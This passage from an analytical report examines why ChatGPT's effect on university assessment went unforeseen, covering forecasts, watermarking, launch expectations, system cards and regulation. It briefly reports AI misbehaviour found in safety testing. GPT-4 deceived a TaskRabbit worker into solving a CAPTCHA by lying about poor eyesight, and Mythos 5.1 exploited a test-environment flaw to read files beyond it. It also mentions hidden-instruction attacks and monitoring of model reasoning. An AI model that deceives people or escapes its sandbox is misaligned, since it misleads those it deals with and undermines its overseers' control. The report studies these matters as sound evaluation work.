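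The article's text was generated, so it should not be read as anyone's considered forecast. Further down, it says the limits of AI writing will last "for the foreseeable future". It also wrongly credits Google Brain with helping to design GPT-3, an error that Liu left in when editing. But the editor's note endorsed the main message, that academics needed to find new ways to teach and assess. The article was an excellent demonstration, because a lecturer could read a whole page about assessment before learning that an AI had written it.

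### Why so few universities acted

Universities largely did not act on these warnings, and the two in the *New Calculator* study issued AI guidance only after the launch. Nobody seems to have investigated why, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

The pandemic probably mattered most. A university that took Dehouche seriously in 2021 would have had to reverse its recent move to at-home exams while it could not safely fill an exam hall.

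The warnings also mostly reached people who could not change university policy. Dehouche's article appeared in *Ethics in Science and Environmental Politics*, a journal that few exam boards read. The guides and classroom experiments were aimed at individual teachers, who could change an assignment but could not arrange an exam for 400 students or rewrite the rules on misconduct. Most of the advice was about teaching with the tools, which was reasonable for an enthusiastic lecturer but gave a university's assessment committee no policy proposals to consider.

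Universities had also dealt with ghostwriters for years. The Sydney article opens with ghostwriting and presents AI as a way to cheat without a ghostwriter, which makes it easy to see GPT-3 as a cheaper version of a familiar problem. The kind of cheating was the same, but the comparison is a very poor guide to the amount, because students using AI no longer had to pay someone or wait for the work.

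Finally, waiting appeared to work. By the autumn of 2022, GPT-3 had been in use for more than two years, and no wave of cheating had followed. An administrator could reasonably have counted this as evidence that the danger was small, but it was weaker evidence about the following year than it seemed, because the models kept improving and getting easier to access.

It seems hard to blame a committee for not moving every exam back into a hall in 2021, but easier to blame universities for skipping simpler precautions. A department could have spent a day putting its own essay questions into GPT-3 and marking the results blind alongside students' work. That would have shown which assignments were already vulnerable, which was worth knowing whether AI-written essays became common in 2022 or 2026.

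### The 2022 survey

In the summer of 2022, Grace repeated her survey with the same wording. She again asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 740 took part, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016. The median forecast for when AI could write a good history essay had moved from 2023 to 2025, and ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed.

The new panel did badly on other tasks too. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT had achieved five of the milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. By the time he wrote, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the 2022 panel expected, and none on time or late. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of AI reaching them so early. The panel also predicted future dates for some things AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten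 a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the panel expected AI to be good enough to win that tournament in 2027.

Alexander suspects that many experts picked a number of years that sounded sensible rather than a date. Someone who always says "about six years" for a fairly hard task will name 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If everyone did this, all the dates would have slipped by six years between the surveys, whereas perfect forecasts would not have moved. The median slip was three years, and the date for the essay slipped by two. So the researchers had learned something from the progress since 2016, but far too little.

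Many of the researchers surveyed also worked on computer vision, robot arms or the like, and may never have given GPT-3 a history question. On this task, a lecturer who had spent an afternoon with GPT-3 was probably better informed than a typical machine-learning researcher. The LSE guide, with its sample answers, came out around when the survey closed.

People who forecast as a hobby might have done somewhat better. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, the combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on AI questions, though by a smaller margin than on questions in general (0.88 against 1.25 on the scoring measure Alexander cites). There were only 56 AI questions, so the difference may not mean much. But they included questions like whether Google would give outside developers access to a language model before April, which is much closer to what a university needed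 to know than whether a machine could write an essay.

The 2025 forecast was still useful, despite being off by two or three years. Universities take years to change how they assess a degree, and in 2024 most of those in the UK were still setting unsupervised online exams. A university that believed the forecast would have had good reason to start work in 2022, and a more accurate date would hardly have changed that decision. The bigger gap was that the survey covered only what machines would be able to do. Somebody still had to infer from "a machine will write a good history essay by 2025" that coursework would stop being reliable evidence at around the same time, and then tell the people who set coursework.

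### Aaronson's lecture and the watermark

One person connected with OpenAI did take that step before the launch. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, was on a year's leave to work on AI safety at the company. In mid-November 2022 he gave a talk to a student club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. He posted the transcript on his blog on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT's release.

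In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson said GPT's essays would get "at least a B in most courses". He said "students everywhere" would soon be sorely tempted to have text models write their term papers, and called this a tiny example of the societal issues the models would raise.

His main project at OpenAI was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that its maker can later recognise. The first use he named for it was preventing academic plagiarism. He also mentioned mass-produced propaganda and impersonating someone's writing style to incriminate them. He reasoned that almost every harmful use he could think of required the user to hide that GPT had written the text, so a reliable way to recognise GPT's text would work against most of them.

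The method changes how OpenAI's server picks each next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) from the model's probabilities. The server normally draws at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Aaronson's scheme makes the draw pseudorandom, which means the server calculates it with a secret key and the results look random to anyone without that key. The key determines a score for every short run of consecutive tokens. When the model rates several tokens as equally likely, the server picks the one that completes the highest-scoring run. (Tokens with unequal probabilities need a more complicated rule.) Readers notice nothing, but the scores in the finished text add up to more than they would by chance, and anyone with the key can check the total.

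An invented example shows how much text this takes. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ordinary writing averages 0.5. The highest of four random scores averages 0.8. In most places a sentence has only one sensible continuation, so suppose the server gets a free choice among four tokens at one position in five and no choice elsewhere. Watermarked text will then average

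0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56.

Over 300 tokens, the average for a human text typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.017. A score of 0.56 is about 3.6 times that far away, and roughly one human text in 6,000 would reach it by chance. Over 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, a human text would almost never score that high. If fewer tokens had several plausible options, the text would need to be longer to carry the same signal. Aaronson had proved a bound of this kind, in which the number of tokens needed depends on the model's average uncertainty about its next token.

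Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working prototype of the watermark, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. The watermark survived if someone changed a few words or reordered some sentences, but Aaronson told his audience that having another AI paraphrase the text would defeat it. He had also considered storing everything GPT wrote in a searchable database. But it would be hard to answer queries without exposing how other people had used GPT, and some text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, is so predictable that a match would not prove GPT wrote it.

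Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases. In the questions afterwards, a student asked whether the company could delay it until May 2026. When Aaronson asked why, the student said, "just until after I graduate", and the audience laughed. The joke worked because everyone in the room understood what the watermark would mean for them. About half of them had tried GPT-3, so they were not typical students, but their reaction suggests that people who had used the models needed no special insight to foresee the effect on university assessment.

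This is the best warning on record from anyone connected with OpenAI. It includes an estimate of quality, a rough date and a remedy that partly worked. However, the B was Aaronson's impression, not the result of a marked test, although GPT-4, a stronger model, later did even better at the University of Reading. "Sorely tempted" is consistent with 2% of students cheating or with half of them doing so. The watermark would have covered only OpenAI's own models, and universities would have needed the company's help to check an essay because only OpenAI would have known the key.

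Aaronson also told the students that he wasn't allowed to discuss the newest systems, or "whether or not they'll blow people's minds when released". He seems much more likely to have meant GPT-4, which was already in development, than ChatGPT, because OpenAI's own staff expected little of ChatGPT.

### What the launch team expected

Journalists have reconstructed the expectations of OpenAI's staff from interviews, mostly months or years after the release. Their accounts agree on the main point, that the company thought it was releasing something minor.

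Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's November 2023 article on the launch in The Atlantic, which Tech Policy Press says drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, describes a betting pool in which nobody guessed above 100,000 users for the first week. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Somebody there suggested a million, and colleagues called this wildly optimistic. These may have been two separate polls, or people may remember one poll differently. If The Verge is right, one employee did foresee the scale, but colleagues dismissed the guess, so it gave the company no reason to prepare.

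Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also had low expectations. The day before the launch, he told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), which credits the New York Times. Two months after the launch, he told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Forbes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company.

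The behaviour of OpenAI's staff supports their account that ChatGPT's success surprised them, though they have some reason to exaggerate. Surprise makes a better story, and a company facing complaints about cheating benefits if nobody could have foreseen the problem. But OpenAI's servers crashed within hours of the launch, which suggests the company hadn't expected so many users. The team also launched just before a holiday, and Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would certainly not have done so had he known it would be a big deal.

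The team's low expectations were also fairly reasonable given the evidence it had. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no interest. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, its text generator for science, after it produced false research. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried a prototype. Only around 10% used it every day, although two, both company founders, kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's fastest-growing product until then, had gained an average of a little over 90,000 users a week on its way to a million. A guess of 100,000 users in ChatGPT's first week was therefore in line with the best precedent the staff had.

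The model was not new either. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, pointed out that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said "we didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and produced the same unwanted outputs they found in ChatGPT. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said their biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up.

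Agarwal's argument holds for faults in a single answer, but not for societal effects, which depend on how many people use the system. A second model that gives the same bad advice as GPT-3.5 adds little that is new. GPT-3.5 could write a student's essay in the summer of 2022, but this hardly mattered to universities while few students knew it existed. A release that added no new abilities could still do great harm to coursework if it brought in millions of users.

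In their interview with Heaven, none of the four mentioned students or universities, although schools had started banning ChatGPT two months earlier. The published interview is edited for length, so this is weak evidence about what they had considered before the launch. Leike said it is "very hard to foresee everything that will actually happen" once people start using a system. That is clearly true in general, but OpenAI had included essay-writing on its own list in 2020.

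The people at OpenAI best placed to make the connection may not have had the chance. According to the passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes, many employees who weren't directly involved, "including those in safety functions", didn't realise the launch had happened. Agarwal and Leike, who had safety roles, did take part, but the passage suggests that the company never asked its safety staff as a whole what might follow.

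### What each of them knew

The table grades each item by the four parts of foresight.

| Who, and when | That it could happen | When | How large | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Yes, as a feat for a machine | 2023 | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI on GPT-3, May 2020 | Yes, in four words | Nothing | Nothing | Restrict access to the model |
| Dehouche, 2021 | Yes, with a sample essay | Already urgent | Nothing | Update the concept of plagiarism |
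| Fyfe's course, before the launch | Yes, with real students | Soon | Nothing | Teach with the tools |
| AI researchers, summer 2022 | Yes, as a feat for a machine | 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |
| LSE, September 2022 | Yes, with sample answers | Already possible | Nothing | Use AI in class |
| University of Sydney, probably 2022 | Yes, by demonstration | "Not too distant future" | The essay might disappear | Rethink assessment |
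| Aaronson, November 2022 | Yes, with a likely grade | "About to" happen | "Students everywhere" tempted | A watermark |
| ChatGPT's launch team, November 2022 | No sign that they discussed it | Knew the launch date | Far too low | Nothing specific to essays |

The column on size is nearly empty, and the lack of estimates probably did more harm than any error about dates. Suppose somebody on the launch team had thought about essays and had accepted the highest guess in the betting pool, 100,000 users. The world has more than 200 million university students, so even if every user had been a student, they would have made up at most one in 2,000. A sensible person would have treated cheating as a minor side effect and gone back to worrying about false answers. OpenAI could therefore have known that ChatGPT wrote passable essays and still seen no reason to warn anyone.

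Nobody, even at OpenAI, could have told universities in October 2022 that a free chatbot would arrive on 30 November. OpenAI had shelved the product that autumn, and its leaders made the final decision about two weeks before the release. The company could have given universities at most two weeks' notice, near the end of the autumn term. That was too little time to move an exam into a hall, but enough for a university to tell its lecturers to try their own questions on the new system.

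An earlier warning could not have included a release date. Aaronson's lecture shows that somebody at OpenAI could have written one by mid-November, and probably well before, since he had already spent months on a tool whose most obvious use was to catch cheating students. OpenAI could have told universities that its models now wrote B-grade essays, that some company would sooner or later release a free, easy-to-use version, and that a watermark existed but was not ready. Nobody had to forecast ChatGPT's popularity to write this, but someone had to decide that universities needed to hear it, and the staff who expected 50,000 users had little reason to think so.

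## What do developers test before a release, and whom do they consult?

Before a release, developers mainly test whether a model gives false or harmful answers, whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe and whether it behaves as they intend. Most of the outsiders they consult specialize in those problems. OpenAI recruited education specialists to test GPT-4, but it published no findings about education. Tests of effects on institutions are still rare, and the law mostly doesn't require them.

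### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT with a blog post but no system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Four of the five limitations that OpenAI listed in the post were about unhelpful answers, such as answers that changed when the user slightly rephrased the question. The fifth was that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and that OpenAI's filter for unsafe content would make mistakes. OpenAI didn't mention schools, students or essays.

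OpenAI asked users to report problematic outputs and ran a feedback contest modelled partly on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. A lecturer could in principle have responded by writing in about coursework, but a competent essay on the causes of the First World War is not a problematic output. It does harm only when a student hands it in as their own work, and nobody could tell from the text whether a student would do that.

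Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a stronger model, GPT-4, much more thoroughly. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, at least three months before ChatGPT came out. According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, economics, healthcare and education. OpenAI chose the fields partly because earlier models had shown risks in them and partly because users were becoming interested in them.

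The experts did red teaming, which means probing a model before release to find harmful or faulty behaviour. OpenAI guessed which areas were most dangerous, had the experts test those, added safeguards and repeated the process. When testing for weapons risks, red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without help. GPT-4 could not, although in one exercise it got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

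OpenAI also ran automated tests. It wrote prompts designed to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and other harmful content, then used software and human reviewers to count how often the model produced such content. This let the company compare versions of GPT-4 quickly during training, but only on kinds of harm that a reviewer can recognise from a single reply.

OpenAI published findings in twelve areas, none of them education. The closest is "overreliance", where OpenAI warned that people who depend on the model may lose skills or never develop them. That matters to universities, but it is a different problem from whether an essay still shows what a student knows. In a passage on bias, OpenAI noted that AI was spreading into fields central to learning and might entrench particular worldviews there. The section on economic impacts covers jobs, wages and inequality.

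OpenAI didn't explain what the education specialists had looked at, so they may have raised cheating in private. New York City had already blocked ChatGPT in its schools by the time the GPT-4 system card came out in March 2023, and OpenAI may have thought the point too obvious to need discussing. It acknowledged that its choice of experts favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. This makes the omission of cheating odder, since most academics regularly mark essays.

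Even a good red-teaming report on essays would have covered only the first part of foresight, which is what the model can do. The weapons testers showed that GPT-4 could help someone trying to develop weapons, but OpenAI noted that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use it that way. An education specialist using the same method could have shown that GPT-4 wrote essays that passed, but not how many students would submit one.

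OpenAI had direct evidence about students' work, because it tested GPT-4 on students' exams. These tests were capability evaluations, which score a model on set tasks to measure what it can do. On the written-answer questions of the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, GPT-4 got 95% of the marks in US history and 91% in world history, but only 39% in English literature. OpenAI checked how many of the questions had appeared in the model's training data, because a model can score well by memorising answers. It concluded that the overlap made little difference overall, though the history exams had only five written-answer questions each and most of them were in the training data.

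All this work used exams to measure the model. OpenAI didn't publish an analysis of how a model with these marks would affect exams that students take at home.

OpenAI was willing to forecast a societal effect when it was worried about one. It feared that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI developers and lower their safety standards, so it recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions and asked them how the timing and publicity of the release would change that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown that a quiet launch has limited effect when a new ability is easy to use, almost certainly a reference to ChatGPT.

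OpenAI called this forecasting experimental, and its predictions are hard to check. Still, similar forecasters could have spent an afternoon estimating how many students would use a free chatbot for coursework within a year of its launch. The estimate might have been badly wrong, but there was no earlier one on record.

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, got early access to GPT-4. It built a tutor called Khanmigo on the model and announced it on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Khan Academy's founder, Salman Khan, has said that OpenAI approached him in the summer of 2022, so OpenAI was talking to educators about a stronger model several months before it launched ChatGPT.

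However, Khan Academy was a product partner whose task was to build something with the model. When OpenAI described its conversations with launch partners in the system card, it reported that GPT-4 made applications easier to build. Khan Academy also doesn't award degrees, so a frank conversation about cheating would probably have been about children's homework. That would have been a useful start, but it wouldn't have covered how a university certifies a graduate.

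### Two system cards from 2026

Developers now publish far more about their tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September and has more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. The table shows how Anthropic divided up the 192 pages that come after the introduction and before the appendix.

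| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends) | 49 | 26% |
| Capabilities, such as coding, science and professional work | 40 | 21% |
| Catastrophic risks, mainly weapons and automated AI research | 31 | 16% |
| The model's own welfare | 27 | 14% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 | 9% |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | 7% |
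| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 | 7% |

Page counts give a rough idea of priorities, but they are a crude measure of effort, since an easy test with many charts can fill more pages than one that took more work. No heading in the card mentions students, schools or universities.

About four pages, or 2%, cover subjects related to the health of an institution, with two on elections and two on influence campaigns. In the influence test, Anthropic had a version of the model without safeguards run a manipulation campaign by itself. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk, but the company classed the result as inconclusive. The model seemed to have reached the top of the test's scale, and the campaign's targets were simulated people. A pre-release test of cheating would have a similar weakness, because simulated students might cheat much more or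 less often than real ones.

Anthropic does measure how its models change its own organisation. It tracks how much they speed up its AI research, because a large enough speed-up would be a serious risk under its safety policy. This takes up only a few pages, but it is a study of how an organisation's work changes when its staff use a model. Anthropic can observe its own staff and has a strong reason to do so, but it would need universities' cooperation to study them in the same way.

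OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and has similar priorities. According to its table of contents, about 50 of the first 70 pages are about alignment and whether people or software could catch the model misbehaving by reading its reasoning. The rest of those pages cover harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, health advice and false statements. An assessment of catastrophic risks follows.

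Some of these tests are much closer to everyday life than anything OpenAI published with ChatGPT. For example, OpenAI tests how the model treats teenagers in six areas, including emotional reliance, which OpenAI had already discussed in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI also tests long conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. It also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

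This improves on the older method of judging one reply at a time. Detecting a societal effect requires a further step, because the effect may be invisible even in a user's whole history. A student's request for 1,500 words on Thomas Hobbes looks much like a request from a retired person who is curious about Hobbes. The problem for universities appears only in the total across many thousands of students, most of whom did nothing that a safety test would flag.

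OpenAI's way of choosing test cases also favours known problems. It builds many of its tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating mistakes, but someone has to recognise a conversation as bad before it can become a test. OpenAI cautions that the failure rates don't show how often a problem occurs in normal use, because it deliberately chose difficult cases. So these tests, like the red teaming of GPT-4, provide little information about the scale of a problem.

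The card does include one large forecasting exercise. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given Codex, its coding agent. The new model was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This seems like a good way to predict how a new model will behave when people give it the same work as before. It would have been much less useful for ChatGPT, where the main change was who used the model and what they used it for.

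Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moved the catastrophic risks close to the front. It assessed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, skipped many parts that have to be there in case something goes wrong but looked exactly as expected. Repeating such checks for every model is worthwhile, since a model can suddenly fail a routine check. But it also means that a card can keep getting longer without the developer considering any new kind of effect.

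### Who sees a model early

Most of the outside testers specialise in the areas that the tests cover. Gray Swan, a security company, attacked GPT-6 Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material that the model had to read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, carried out OpenAI's external alignment evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI works on its own, tested the ability of Anthropic's model to automate AI research.

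Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, but outsiders can catch things that a company's own staff miss. During external testing, one partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic published the incident although it rated it low severity.

Individual red teamers also still take part. The *GPT-4o System Card* thanks dozens of them by name, but the names alone don't show what each person tested or whether anyone acted on the results.

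Governments can have considerably more influence than these testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave access only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It planned a general release in the following weeks. A developer can therefore brief an outside body before a launch and change its plans in response, but no university body is known to have had that kind of influence.

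Developers have also set up advisory councils, but only well after their chatbots were in wide use. In August 2025, about two years after opening its Claude chatbot to the public, Anthropic announced a Higher Education Advisory Board chaired by Rick Levin, a former president of Yale. OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

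Such councils came too late to affect the original releases, though they can advise on later ones. They are probably more helpful for foreseeing effects if their members see a product before the public does. A red teamer gets an unreleased model and a specific task, while a council member who gives only general advice will learn about a model's effects at the same time as everyone else.

Developers can reasonably give most of their attention to catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Expert testers are scarce, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause deaths, which can't be undone, whereas a university can bring back exam halls. But these are weak reasons to ignore education entirely. OpenAI could have asked ten people who run university exams to try GPT-3.5 for a day, for a tiny fraction of what it spent on testing GPT-4.

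### How much developers report

System cards from two leading companies may not be typical of the industry. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources on their own. The rest came from developers, some of whom compared their own models with other companies'.

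The researchers looked for seven subjects in each developer's release report:

- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- differences in how well a model works for different groups;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

They scored each subject from 0 to 3 for detail. A report got 0 for leaving the subject out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. The score measured only how much a report disclosed, so a badly designed test could score 3 if the report described it fully.

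Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64. (The release reports alone were even thinner, with an average of 0.56 for companies. The 0.77 appears to include what developers published later.)

The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. A release report got a zero for any of the seven subjects it left out, but an outside study of bias didn't get a zero for ignoring energy use. The researchers also searched for outside papers on these subjects and kept only the peer-reviewed ones, which are likely to be detailed.

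The study's tables allow a fairer comparison. Each of the 186 release reports could have covered seven subjects, for a total of 1,302 possible entries, and developers reported nothing for 873 of them, about two-thirds. When they did report something, their average score works out at roughly 1.7. There is still a gap in detail, but most of the headline difference comes from developers not reporting at all.

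Coverage varied a lot by subject. Half of the release reports included something on sensitive content, compared with 17% on privacy and 8% on the workers who label data and moderate content. Scores also varied by company, with Google averaging 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero on everything. Anthropic publishes a great deal about safety but reported little on these subjects.

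Reporting has also become less detailed over time. The only model in the sample from the spring of 2020, almost certainly GPT-3, averaged 1.29 and got full marks for bias, which fits the attention OpenAI's researchers gave to bias in the GPT-3 paper. The 22 models from the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.28, though the average rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. Part of the decline may come from companies that joined the sample later and never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely with its most recent release.

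To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person also said that developers play down bias in the current political climate. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

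Other reasons were more practical. Interviewees said good methods didn't exist for most of the subjects, designing them took a lot of time, and some organisations lacked the staff. Sensitive content got the most attention partly because it is easier to measure, and partly because business customers worry that an offensive reply from a chatbot will damage their reputation.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and few participants came from outside Europe and North America. But several of the answers were unflattering to the interviewees' own industry, which makes them more believable. The answers also fit the scores, since environmental reporting was fairly common until it fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so developers evidently knew how to do it.

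None of the seven subjects is a social effect like ChatGPT's effect on university assessment. Reuel and colleagues distinguished a model's properties from its effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and work. They left out society-level evaluation because those effects depend on how people deploy a system, so their scores don't measure how often developers study effects on institutions. Developers probably rarely do, because the reasons for skipping the seven subjects apply even more strongly to coursework. The methods are less developed, and few business customers would choose a model because its developer had studied university assessment.

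The researchers also point out that developers of a general model often lack the knowledge to assess every use that other companies make of it. This is a good defence for a company that only sells access to a model, but a much weaker one for OpenAI in the case of ChatGPT, because it built both the model and the product.

Outsiders can sometimes run the tests that developers don't. The Reading experiment, a third-party evaluation, was a more realistic test of university assessment than anything OpenAI published, but it came after students already had the tool. Outsiders usually can't test a product before its release unless the developer lets them, and they tend to study models that are already popular. Their work is therefore much more useful for measuring an effect than for warning about it.

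### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier models was in force when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If companies run some evaluations only when regulation forces them to, whether they test for a particular effect may depend on whether the newer laws cover it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering an effect on education. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A free product that made coursework unreliable across Europe within one winter would arguably count as such a risk.

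Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. It names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, so a company could add damage to education to its list. But the company first decides this itself, and its decision stands unless a regulator disagrees.

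These rules influence what companies test. Anthropic brings in outside evaluators as part of a compliance framework that covers both the EU code and California's law. Its influence-campaign test, with the simulated targets, is meant to measure harmful manipulation, one of the code's four named risks. If the code had also named damage to educational assessment, Anthropic's card would very likely have a section on it.

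The AI Act has separate rules for education, which treat AI as high-risk when schools or universities use it to decide admissions, mark work or watch for cheating during exams. These rules cover a program that a university buys to mark essays, but would not normally cover the chatbot that wrote them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers only harm that comes about in certain ways, such as through help with weapons, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and cheating on coursework isn't among them. Even if the harm to universities ran into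 billions of dollars, it wouldn't count as property damage from a single incident, because it would consist of lost staff time and less trustworthy degrees, spread over thousands of courses and several years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law and also targets disasters. Neither state's law would require a developer to warn universities if it discovered before a launch that its product would make a common form of assessment unreliable. The EU's rules would require the developer to act only if the risk counted as systemic, and its reports would go to regulators rather than to the people who set exams.

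## Why do such effects appear only after release?

A developer can test a model before release, but the model's effect on society also depends on how many people use it, what they use it for and what the institutions around them rely on. Tests reproduce few of these conditions. Seven causes help explain why ChatGPT's effect on university assessment became visible only after the launch. Some were limits on what anyone could have known in November 2022, while others came from what OpenAI and the universities chose to examine.

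### The harm is not in the output

OpenAI looked for faults before the launch. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did much the same. Breaking a model means getting it to produce something it shouldn't, such as working malware. These testers had no reason to report a good essay on the First World War, because neither the request nor the essay is harmful in itself.

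The changes that made ChatGPT safer by OpenAI's measures may even have made it more useful for cheating. Schulman's standard for release was that ChatGPT should do better than the language models already available on factuality and other safety issues. The people who rated its replies during training also favoured helpful and truthful ones. These were sensible aims, but helpfulness and truthfulness also make for a better essay. Factual errors like the one in the essay that Dehouche got from GPT-3 can expose a student who cheats, and a more truthful model makes fewer of them.

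In the taxonomy that Reuel and colleagues use, tests of a model are connected to studies of its effects on society. The tests flag potential harms, and studies of people using the model show how those harms turn out. OpenAI could easily have tested ChatGPT's essays by asking a few lecturers to mark them. Its researchers had also put essay fraud on their list of misuses in 2020, without running a test. This cause therefore explains why OpenAI's tests missed the effect, but it doesn't explain why its staff missed it too.

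### The effect depends on how many people use the system

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the students on a course know the material, and that 80% of those who do write a good essay. Of the students who don't know it, 20% write a good essay anyway, through copying, luck or a talent for sounding informed. This is twice the rate in the invented class described earlier, so the essay starts out as somewhat weaker evidence. An examiner reading a good essay wants to know how likely its author is to know the material.

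The examiner can use Bayes' rule to find the probability that a student who wrote a good essay knows the material. This is the share of the class who know the material and wrote a good essay, divided by the share who wrote a good essay whether or not they know it. The first share is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The second depends on how many of the other students use AI, assuming that those who do also write good essays at the 80% rate.

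| Other students who use AI | How many of the others write a good essay | Chance that a good essay's author knows the material |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.56 / 0.62 = 90% |
| Half | 50% | 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.56 / 0.71 = 79% |
| All | 80% | 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.56 / 0.80 = 70% |

In the last row, the essay provides no evidence, because the examiner knew before reading it that 70% of the class knew the material.

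The model is identical in all three rows, so a developer who tested it for a year would find the same essays whichever row the university was about to end up in. Students who never use the tool also lose. A capable student who works alone writes the same essay in every row, but the examiner has less and less reason to believe it is the student's own work.

A small trial couldn't have revealed the problem either. If one in ten of the other students used AI, the chance would drop only from 90% to 88%, a change nobody would notice in a single course. Even if every tester of the ChatGPT prototype had been a student who cheated with it, universities would have carried on as before.

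The number of users seems to be the most important of the seven causes for the size of the effect, and OpenAI's staff badly underestimated it. But anyone with a rough idea of how essays work could have filled in the table in 2020, without knowing how popular ChatGPT would be, and seen that widespread use would be serious. They couldn't have known which row would apply, or when.

### Price and interface mattered more than capability

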